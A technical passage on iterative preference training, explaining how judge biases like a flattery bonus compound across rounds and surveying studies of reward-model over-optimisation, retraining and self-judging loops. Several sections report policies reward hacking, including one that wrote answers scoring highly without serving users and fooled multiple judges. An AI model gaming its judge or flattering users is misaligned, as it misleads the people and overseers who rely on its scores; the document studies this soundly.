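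A bias too small to notice in any one round can eventually exceed the noise. After one round, the noise is five times the bias. After four rounds, the noise has contributed 2 and the bias 0.8. Both reach 5 at round 25, and by round 100 the bias has contributed 20 and the noise 10.

For a feature that many answers share, the crossover comes much sooner, because the errors on separate pairs average out within each round. In the running example, 1,000 random pairs would include about 320 with one flattering and one plain answer. The labels on those pairs give an estimate of the bonus with a standard error of about 0.11. The bonus is 0.5, so it already exceeds the noise in the first round. The slow crossover matters more for rare features or very small rounds.

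The square-root rule also requires each round's error to be unpredictable from the earlier ones. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, explains that with a constant penalty the final policy's shortfall depends on the average of the errors from all rounds. That average shrinks towards zero only under certain conditions, such as this one. *StaQ* (2025) points out that developers often reuse the previous round's network and much of its data, so the errors tend to be correlated. In a test in simple environments, averaging still brought the error below that of the latest round, so some of the error cancelled out.

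Even a weak correlation between errors matters over many rounds. If each round's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in any two rounds have a correlation of 0.1, the total error after 25 rounds has a standard deviation of 9.2. It would be 5 if the errors were uncorrelated.

A frozen reward model is the extreme case. Suppose annotators make random mistakes that happen to slightly favour answers with bullet points. A reward model fitted to their labels learns to give those answers a small bonus, which it then applies in every later round. The error therefore grows in proportion to T, as a bias would. After 25 rounds, an error of 1 has become 25, rather than the 5 expected if errors were independent between rounds. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels makes these errors vary randomly again, although keeping the old labels in the mix preserves part of them.

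### When a bias outweighs quality

In the running example, flattering and plain answers are equally good, so only the bonus affects which one the judge prefers. Usually the answers also differ in quality. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The plain one deserves 4.0 and the flattering one deserves 3.7, but the judge adds 0.5 for flattery and scores it 4.2. The flattering answer therefore scores 0.2 higher, and with β at 0.71 its log-odds rise by 0.28 a round. Starting from 20%, its probability reaches 50% after five rounds.

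If the flattering answer deserves only 3.3, the judge scores it 3.8 and the plain answer wins by 0.2. Flattery now declines by 0.28 a round and is down to 6% after five rounds. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, but it changes the winner only when the bonus is larger than the real gap in quality. Otherwise it slows the improvement.

The first case is a small example of over-optimisation, the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. Over the five rounds, the judge's average score rises from 4.04 to 4.10, while average true quality falls from 3.94 to 3.85.

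*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* generalises this to any number of answers and any behaviour. After one ideal round, the average amount of the behaviour changes by

covariance(behaviour, e^(score/β)) / W

where the covariance is over the original policy's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have the larger weights. If training is gentle, the change in the share of answers with a feature is approximately

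p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

An auditor can measure the gap between the two average scores before training. In the running example, the approximation gives a rise of 0.16 × 0.7, or 11 percentage points. The exact rise is 13 points.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns the gap from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. For example, if nine in ten agreeing answers are slightly favoured, with log-odds of +1, and the tenth is so bad that its log-odds are −10, agreement wins about 66% of the comparisons but its average score is 0.1 lower. The specimen audit converted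 a win rate of 62% into a bonus of half a point, which assumes that the bonus is about the same for every answer.

The researchers then measured the gap in public reward models, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

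They tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by sampling several answers per prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its predecessor. These results are good evidence about the direction of the change but weaker evidence about growth over rounds, because picking the best of several answers doesn't update the model. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the predicted increase.

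When a judge favours flattery on some prompts and disfavours it on others, the overall share of flattery can hide rapid growth on the prompts where the judge favours it. Suppose the judge favours flattery by 0.2 on 35% of prompts and disfavours it by 0.2 on the rest, and that flattery starts at 20% on every prompt. The overall share first dips to 19%, returns to 20% after four rounds, reaches 29% after ten, and keeps rising towards 35%. An auditor who looked only at the overall share would see little change over the first four rounds, while flattery on the prompts where the judge favours it would have more than doubled, to 43%.

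A trend can also reverse on a single prompt. T rounds act like one round with a penalty of β/T, and the highest-scoring answers dominate when the penalty is small. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1, while plain answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Flattering answers then average 1 and plain answers average 0.03. If each round multiplies probabilities by e^(0.7 × score), the flattering share rises from 20% to 32% and then 38%. But the plain answers that score 3 grow faster from the start, and by the third round they are common enough to reduce the flattering share to 24%. After the fourth round it is 8%. If the scores were swapped between the two groups, a few flattering answers with exceptional scores could take over late in a run that had looked safe.

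### Retraining on the answers people pick

In some loops, the developer trains the next model on whatever people chose, with no explicit penalty and no rejected answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this arrangement in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models.

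In their model, the generator produces K candidates and a judge picks one with probability proportional to e^score. The next generator learns to imitate the picks. As K becomes very large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^score and rescales. This is the same formula as before with β = 1, so people who choose their favourite pictures are in effect doing preference training, even if they don't mean to. Picking for t rounds has the same effect as one round of penalised training at β = 1/t.

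The change is slower with few candidates, because each round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K. In the running example, a judge that picks one answer from each pair raises flattery from 20% to 24% in one round. Out of 100 pairs, 4 have two flattering answers and 32 have one, and the judge picks the flattering answer in about 20 of those 32. With very many candidates, the first round would raise flattery to 29%. After five rounds, flattery reaches 45% with pairs and 75% with very many candidates.

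Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^score rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that this variance eventually vanishes. Only the answers with the highest score remain. They keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the loop doesn't necessarily end with a single answer. In the running example, plain answers would eventually disappear, even though they are just as good.

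Mixing in data from the original model can prevent this. If picked answers make up less than 1/K of each round's training data (less than half for pairs, less than a quarter for groups of four), the theorem gives a fixed upper limit on the policy's distance from the original, however many rounds follow. For example, if a third of the data are picks from pairs and the rest are original answers, no answer can become more than twice as likely as it was at the start. This caps flattery at 40% in the running example, and the calculation for this judge settles well below that limit, at about 22%.

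The team tested these results on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, a simulated judge selected 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. When the judge favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as planes, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

A second judge had a bias that a developer might more easily overlook because it looks neutral. It favoured any picture that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes drifted steadily apart. Three separate runs gave similar results. When the researchers mixed two parts real pictures with one part selected ones, the shares stayed nearly even, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

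That last result is better than the theorem guarantees. The judge kept one image in 20. If each was chosen from 20 candidates, the guarantee would apply only if selected images made up less than 5% of the data, and here they made up a third. The condition is therefore probably stricter than necessary. However, the experiment used images and training by imitation, and a language model trained on preference pairs may respond differently to the same mixture.

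### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats every prompt separately, as if the policy could learn any behaviour on one prompt without affecting the others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so if it learns to flatter people who share their cover letters, it may also start to flatter people who share their business plans, even if the judge never rewarded that. Limited capacity can also have the opposite effect and prevent the policy from reaching the ideal distribution. Shu and colleagues and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* both acknowledge the gap between their exact solutions and models of limited size, but neither offers a way to predict how far a given bias will spread to other prompts.

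A bias also has more influence when developers pair the best of four answers with the worst, as Yuan and colleagues did, than when they pair answers at random. Suppose the scores of equally flattering answers have a standard deviation of one point, and 20% of answers are flattering and get the usual bonus. With random pairs, 24% of the chosen answers and 16% of the rejected ones are flattering. With the best and worst of four, the figures are 29% and 13%. Training responds to the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which nearly doubles.

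Partial training has the opposite effect. Developers limit the number of updates and often stop early, so the actual step may be a small fraction of bonus/β. In practice, they can estimate the step by measuring the bias before and after a round. If flattery goes from 20% to 26% in the first round, the log-odds have risen by 0.34, and four more equal steps would bring it to 58%. But small errors in the two measurements grow as the forecast extends over more rounds. With 1,000 answers checked before the round and 1,000 after it, the 95% range for the fifth round runs from 35% to 78%. A forecast from a single round is therefore too imprecise to support much beyond a decision to keep measuring.

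The formula is a poor guide to features that the policy hardly ever shows. It keeps a probability of zero at zero, but a language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. The formula therefore predicts that even a habit found in one in 100,000 answers would grow to half of all answers in about 17 rounds at a step of 0.7. But the judge can reward only what the policy writes. A round with 40,000 sampled answers has about a 67% chance of containing no example of that habit, in which case no label directly favours it. The habit may therefore start growing several rounds late, when it happens to appear in a sample or when training on something else makes it more common.

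## Training rounds against a separate judge

The calculations so far included a half-point bonus for flattery in the judge's scores without specifying its cause. The cause matters in a real loop because the developer must decide between rounds whether to keep the judge or retrain it on fresh labels. Retraining can correct a bonus peculiar to one reward model, but not one that reflects the labellers' own taste.

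### A judge that never changes

The standard experiment on a fixed judge is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against one of the small reward models, which stayed fixed throughout. The gold judge scored the policy's answers during training, but the policy was not trained on those scores.

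The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The starting policy scores 0, and one point is one standard deviation of the gold judge's scores. The coefficients a and b depend on the judge. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β already means the penalty here.) When the judge picks the best of n answers from the unchanged starting policy, the last term is b × d instead of b × log d. The researchers chose this second formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

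Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4 (invented values). The gold score is 1.00 at d = 1, 1.45 at d = 2 and 1.68 at d = 3. It peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, the point where log d = a/b − 1. By d = 10 it has fallen to 0.79, and at d = 12.2 it is back to zero, so the policy is no better than before training. The small judge's score grew roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, so it would have more than doubled between the gold score's peak and d = 10.

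For any values of a and b, this curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that continued for nearly three times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would lose everything it had gained.

A larger reward model postpones the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same for reward models of all sizes, while b was lower for larger ones. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. The size of the policy mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

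The KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. A penalty alone could prevent the decline, but only if it was strong enough to limit the improvement too. A penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough when they trained five reward models and used either the lowest of the five scores or an average that was lowered when the models disagreed. Because all five learned from the same labels, this method protects against one model's peculiarities but not against a bias in the labels.

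The curves measure how much quality the policy loses, but not what it does instead, which seems to depend on the judge. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), policies learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect under another. Both reward models rewarded something they could not verify. Sycophancy persisted without growing when a reward model failed to detect it but did not reward it, as the growth formula predicts for a bonus of zero. The researchers conjecture that it would grow under a judge that rewards agreement.

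### What retraining ought to achieve

Gao and colleagues say that regression to the mean lowers a, because part of any high score is luck. They attribute the decline, which b governs, mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

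Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers should help with the second problem. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the formula becomes

gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With four rounds, the gold score in the example at d = 10 is 6.3 instead of 0.79. The peak is four times as high and occurs at four times the distance. In general, k rounds would multiply the best attainable score by k, which is hard to believe for large k. Gao and colleagues, who had not run the experiment, say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. It assumes that a and b stay the same throughout and that the distances add up.

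### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues ran this experiment with small models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gold judge, which Coste and colleagues had also used, had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold judge labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a reward model fitted to the labels. They ran most arrangements eight times with different random seeds.

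Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round started from the original policy. This is probably because later reward models were trained on the answers the policy had used to exploit earlier ones, along with the gold judge's unfavourable labels for those answers.

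The researchers compared several ways of carrying things over from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All of them, only the latest, or a fixed-size sample from every round | Keeping all was best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200. The other two were similar. |
| Reward models | The latest alone, the average or lowest of all the scores, or a model with averaged weights | There was little to choose between them at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to the result of keeping all labels. |
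| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend of earlier ones | The original was the most reliable and the latest the worst. The blend improved steadily. |

Policies that continued from the previous round did not fully recover from early over-optimisation. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When policies started fresh each round, with labels handled the same way, the score improved every round. Long training had also made the continuing policies' answers less varied, so a better reward model had fewer distinct answers to choose from. Blending helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

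Gains flattened after about three rounds for most arrangements, partly because the reward model was by then close to the gold judge and there was less left to correct. The number of labels may also have limited the gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. The best attainable gold score grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

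That square root is 2.63, 2.76, 2.83 and 2.88 for 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons. The second thousand adds 0.13, the third 0.07 and the fourth 0.05, so the first of the three extra batches provides about half of their total benefit. This would produce much the same flattening Wolf and colleagues saw, but the calculation accounts only for the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues took all their answers from one fixed policy and selected among them instead of training on them.

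The number of labels may explain much of Wolf's result. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That threshold may not apply to other models, but Wolf's first reward model had only 1,000, so the first round may have been an unusually weak baseline. Collecting fresh labels must matter too, because the gold score also improved in the runs that used only the latest 1,000. No run used 4,000 labels collected at the start, which would show how much of the advantage of keeping all labels came from having more of them.

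The experiment gives little support to the prediction that the best score grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It is an imperfect test, because the best arrangement returned to the original policy each time, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes. However, the arrangement in which they did add up performed worst.

Four rounds also did not eliminate over-optimisation. In every round, the reward model's scores and the gold judge's diverged again once the policy had changed enough. Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated retraining is certain to stabilise only under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

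### Errors that fresh labels cannot remove

In Wolf's experiment, the gold judge both labelled the answers in every round and measured whether the policy had improved. A bias in the judge would therefore have affected the training and then counted as improvement.

Suppose the gold judge had the half-point bonus for flattery from the running example. After three rounds in which each policy becomes the next reference model, the share of flattering responses rises from 20% to 67%. The gold judge's average score rises steadily, by 0.24 points in total, even though true quality hasn't changed.

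More labels would only make the reward model more certain that flattery is worth half a point.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. Their curves measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. No experiment in which one gold judge both labels and evaluates can measure that second gap. Wolf's results are good evidence that retraining removes errors peculiar to a reward model, but they don't show what happens to a taste that the labellers share.

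A reward model can also acquire a bias that its labeller does not have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy whose answers tended to be better when they contained a particular word. GPT-4.1 labelled the data by ranking the answers. When two answers differed in little else, it ranked the one without the word higher 79% of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, so the reward model learned to reward it. On matched pairs, answers with the word scored about 0.6 points higher on average. Training then raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

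Retraining had something to correct here, but it took five rounds to largely suppress the word's increase. In each round, Hahm and colleagues added new labels, fitted a new reward model to all the labels so far, and restarted from the original policy. The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth.

The delay arose because the new answers came from the previous round's best policy, which used the word almost every time. Most new pairs therefore had the word in both answers and contained no information about it, so they diluted the old, misleading pairs without contradicting them. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the reward model had lost part of what it relied on to recognise good answers. The policy was artificial, so these speeds may not carry over to ordinary models. But the experiment shows that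 restarting from the original policy is not enough when a single round can take a feature from 19% of answers to nearly all of them.

Retraining might even make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. The policy's answers earn a score today, but they also become the data for tomorrow's reward model. The full effect of a change in the policy is therefore

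effect on today's score + effect through tomorrow's reward model

Ordinary training uses only the first of the two terms. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the policy then concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In their small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

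This only appears to contradict Wolf, because the two set-ups differ. In the theory, each new reward model learns only from the current policy's answers. Wolf's best arrangement kept all the earlier labels, so the reward model still had ordinary answers to compare with the strange ones. Larger reward models also did better in Wolf's runs, as the theory would suggest. The theory also assumes that each policy leads to exactly one best reward model, which real neural networks do not guarantee. The theory is a reason to keep old labels and to be suspicious of very small reward models, but not to stop retraining.

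### Judges that agree equally well but train differently

Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether this agreement predicts what happens in training. They used scores from a gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to fine-tune smaller judges. These were either reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before giving a score, or non-reasoning judges, which give the score straight away. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

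The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | The gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Rose, then fell steeply |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.86 | Kept rising to a very high level |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 0.89 | Kept rising to a very high level |
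| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Stayed low while the training judge's scores rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, with shorter reasoning | 0.86 | Lower on average than with full reasoning |

Three of these judges have the same agreement, 0.86, but quite different effects in training. The judge with an agreement of 0.88 gave worse training results than one of the 0.86 judges that is less than a third its size. A difference of a few hundredths in agreement is therefore not a sound reason to choose one judge over another.

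Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Larger judges took longer to exploit, and policies trained against them reached a higher peak score from the gold judge, much as Gao and colleagues had found. By the end of training, though, most policies received the maximum score from the judge they trained against and a poor score from the gold judge. A KL penalty did not prevent this.

With the two judges that used full reasoning, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers describe one policy in detail, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had learned to write answers that earned high scores from judges without giving users what they had asked for. It used the same method in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this method,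 but the gold judge still gave those answers high scores.

The deception also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in a public benchmark. On the creative writing part, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. On the harder general prompts, it won 39% of the time against a stronger opponent. In a later run with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, the policy reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on the general prompts. The deception transferred less well for policies based on Qwen models, which scored lower on the benchmark.

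When the policy was trained against the weak judges, its gold score fell, which revealed the problem. The reasoning judges were better, but the policy trained against them learned to exploit a weakness that the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 had in common, so every score rose. A second judge is useful as a monitor only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, and models from different families, or even different companies, may still share them.

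This was one long run against a fixed judge, so it does not show what retraining the judge between rounds would have done. Retraining on fresh labels from the same gold judge would probably have made things worse, because the gold judge gave the misleading answers high scores and the next training judge would have learned to do the same.

### What each choice costs

A fixed reward model is the cheapest judge to run because it needs labels only once, and a single audit describes the version that will score every round. But that audit becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the kind of answers the developer tested. Meta's chatbot reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. A fixed judge therefore suits short runs, and the developer still needs some trusted scores along the way to tell when answer quality has started to fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*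 suggests using those scores for frequent checks with mild penalties. Such checks improved quality, while rare checks with severe penalties hardly made a difference, even though the expected penalty was the same.

Retraining requires new labels in every round and a new audit of every version, because severity and feature bonuses may change from one reward model to the next. Keeping all the old labels worked best in Wolf's comparison, but it also means each reward model takes more compute to train than the last. Over four rounds, the reward models train on a total of ten batches of labels instead of four, and over ten rounds, on 55 instead of ten. This is manageable for small models. One of Wolf's four-round runs took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold judge took another 18.

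Before paying for new labels, a developer can run the audit's flattery test on both the labellers and the reward model. Suppose the reward model picks the flattering answer in 62% of evenly matched pairs. If the labellers pick it in 50%, the bias comes from the reward model and retraining can correct it, though Hahm's experiment suggests that this may take several rounds. If the labellers also pick it in 62%, retraining will reproduce the bias in full, and the money is better spent on changing how they judge.

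Switching to a judge from another model family helps less than one might expect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reward models from the policy's own family raised its answers' scores by a fixed amount, but the policy could not exploit them more easily than other reward models. An increase that is the same for all of a policy's answers cancels when the judge compares them with one another, just as severity does. How easily the policy could exploit a reward model depended more on that model's capability.

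Reasoning judges need the most computing power. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours, or some 7,700 processor-hours in total. The judge that used full reasoning wrote nearly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per verdict, compared with about 200 for the version with shorter reasoning and 43 for the shortest. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring them one at a time, because each answer in a group is paired with every other. The reasoning judges did well only when they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which not every provider makes available.

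That spending gets the developer a judge that resists crude exploitation for longer. The budget should also cover people to read a sample of answers at regular intervals, especially after a sudden jump in the scores, because reading the answers exposed the problem in Liu's experiment.

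## Training rounds in which the model judges itself

In a self-judging loop, the judge and the policy share weights, so training the policy can also shift the judge's biases. An audit of the judge therefore describes it for only one round. With a separate judge, the developer decides when the judge changes.

The change could help or harm. A model that learns to flatter may start to rate flattery more highly, but a model that learns to answer well may also get better at recognising good answers. A small extension of the growth formula covers both cases. Suppose the judge's bonus for flattery rises by k points for each point that flattery's log-odds rise in the policy:

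bonus now = original bonus + k × (log-odds now − log-odds at the start)

When k is zero, the judge stays constant, as in the basic formula. If k is positive and the reference model resets each round, each step is 1 + k/β times the previous one. In the earlier example, where the bonus grows by 30% a round, k is about 0.21. If k is slightly negative, the steps shrink and flattery levels off.

No experiment described below measured k, but some of the results suggest how strongly one role can affect another.

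### Longer answers and better judging

Yuan and colleagues started this line of work with an experiment on Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. They then trained it with two rounds of DPO, using its own scores to form the preference pairs.

| Measurement | Before the DPO rounds | After one round | After two rounds |
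|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the DPO rounds included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the judging instructions better. However, overall agreement can rise while one bias gets worse. The test also used answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model judged the much longer answers it was now writing.

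Response length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The judge's bias toward longer responses may have increased, but the second round also had nearly twice as many preference pairs, which could explain the faster growth.

The growth in length doesn't prove that quality fell. An answer of 1,092 characters is under 200 words, and some questions need a longer one. In a small blind evaluation, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions, and each later model had a larger advantage over a baseline without preference training. But people and GPT-4 may both prefer long answers simply because they are long, so neither the human nor the GPT-4 results show whether the added text was useful detail or padding. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they don't know whether the model was exploiting its own scoring.

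A fairer test is AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical adjustment to compare answers as if they were equally long. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds. Mean length rose from 1,324 to 1,882 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%. As judged by GPT-4o, much of the improvement in that run did not depend on length.

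In the original experiment, accuracy fell over the two DPO rounds from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual ones, while scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when each round should stop. Without this outside check, the results might have been worse.

### A bias that grew sharply in one round

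Yuan's DPO rounds trained the model only on answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also trained the model's judging. In each round, a version of Llama 3 8B wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times. Acting as a meta-judge, it then compared two of its own judgements of the same answer and picked the one it judged more accurate. In the first two of the four rounds, the model trained on pairs of winning and losing judgements as well as the usual pairs of answers.

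By the usual measure, the method worked. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for a self-rewarding loop without the meta-judge. (Both loops had a rule that favoured shorter answers when scores were close.) But the meta-judge became far more biased between the first round and the second:

| Measurement | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the judgement that gives the higher score | 63% | 98% |
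| Position bias, all comparisons | 44% | 68% |
| Position bias when both judgements give the same score | 48% | 88% |

In log-odds, the preference for higher scores rose from 0.53 to 3.74 in one round, a sevenfold increase. The invented judge's bias in the earlier example grew by 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures a preference between judgements and the second a bonus for a feature of answers, but 30% was evidently not an extreme assumption.

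The model was trained to write answers and to score them, but not to act as a meta-judge. Its behaviour as a meta-judge changed as a side effect, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that training one role can change another.

The position figures are harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't define the percentage. They describe a growing preference for whichever judgement comes first. If the percentage is the share of comparisons that the first judgement wins, 50% is neutral and the meta-judge slightly favoured the second judgement to begin with. They had shown every pair in both orders and reweighted the results to offset the bias, but it persisted, and they say it hindered further improvement in the third round.

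The preference for high scores then made the judge more lenient. If judgements with higher scores nearly always win, training teaches the judge to give higher scores. Wu and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of answers from the original Llama model, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the answers were the same, the whole increase was due to leniency. If the judge had been scoring the policy's own new answers, the same increase could easily have been mistaken for an improvement in the answers.

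Whether the judge became more accurate depends on whether its rankings are compared with those of humans or GPT-4. Leaving out ties, its agreement with humans started at 64.6%, went to 62.0% and 68.3% in the first two rounds, then fell to 65.2% and 64.8% in the next two. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of that movement may be chance. Its agreement with GPT-4, on pairs of answers that the judge itself had picked as best and worst, rose from 73.5% to 79.3% over the four rounds.

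Wu and colleagues attribute the later decline in agreement with humans to the difference between human-written answers and the model's own. Another possibility is that the judge increasingly favoured qualities that GPT-4 also favours but people don't. The two tests used different answers, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. But agreement with humans peaked after two rounds of preference training, which is when Yuan's experiment stopped, so the improvement in judging seen there might not have lasted through further rounds either.

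### Leniency at the top of the scale

When one judge scores both answers in a pair, constant leniency raises both scores equally and doesn't change the gap between them, unless the scores approach the top of the scale. The scale in Wu's experiment stops at 5, so once most answers score close to 5, a good answer and a very good one receive nearly the same score.

The many-facet Rasch model shows how quickly this happens. On the 0 to 3 scale from the earlier example, a rater of average severity gives two answers with qualities of 1.0 and 2.0 expected grades of 2.22 and 2.67. A rater who is more lenient by three log-odds gives them 2.95 and 2.98. The difference shrinks from 0.45 to 0.03, which a little noise or a tiny bonus for style can outweigh. Subtracting the average leniency doesn't restore the difference, because nearly every individual grade is a 3.

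Human examiners can reach the same ceiling, but the harshest and most lenient raters in the tissue examination were only 2.27 log-odds apart. An examination board can also compare a lenient rater with others, and it doesn't reward examiners for generosity. Wu's loop had no independent judge for comparison, and its meta-judge favoured the judge's more generous judgements.

Although the instructions asked for whole numbers, the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions between good answers. Averaging 11 scores also helped. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that saturation made the judge worse at telling answers apart and made further improvement hard to detect.

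### Small models and disagreement between rounds

Self-judging is harder for small models, whose judgements are less reliable to begin with. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried it on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. When they prompted these models to grade answers, performance fell in the first round of preference training. They therefore used a score that needs no written judgement:

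score = log(probability under the current policy) − log(probability under the initial model)

An answer scores well if fine-tuning has made it more likely. This avoids poor written judgements, but it rewards any habit, good or bad, that fine-tuning has already strengthened.

They attribute the decline to pairs of answers that are similar in quality. The judge has to pick one answer from each pair, more or less at random, and DPO treats the choice as certain. The policy learns this accidental preference and applies it when labeling the next round. The noise then becomes a consistent error, much as random labeling mistakes do when a developer freezes a reward model.

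*CREAM* reduces this overconfidence by checking whether successive versions of the model agree:

1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current policy and the previous version each rank the five answers.
3. Five answers make ten pairs. The consistency C is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. (The paper calculates it from Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, as (τ + 1)/2.)
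4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, as usual.
5. The policy trains on a mixture of the normal label and its opposite: C × DPO loss + (1 − C) × DPO loss with the two answers swapped.

Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers, however large it already is. The mixed loss is instead lowest when the policy's implied probability of preferring the chosen answer equals C. The target gap is 2.2 log-odds when C is 0.9 and 0.4 when C is 0.6. When C is 0.5, the target gap is zero, so the policy is trained to treat the two answers as equally good.

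The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions for Llama 3.

| Rounds of preference training | Plain self-rewarding | *CREAM* |
|---|---|---|
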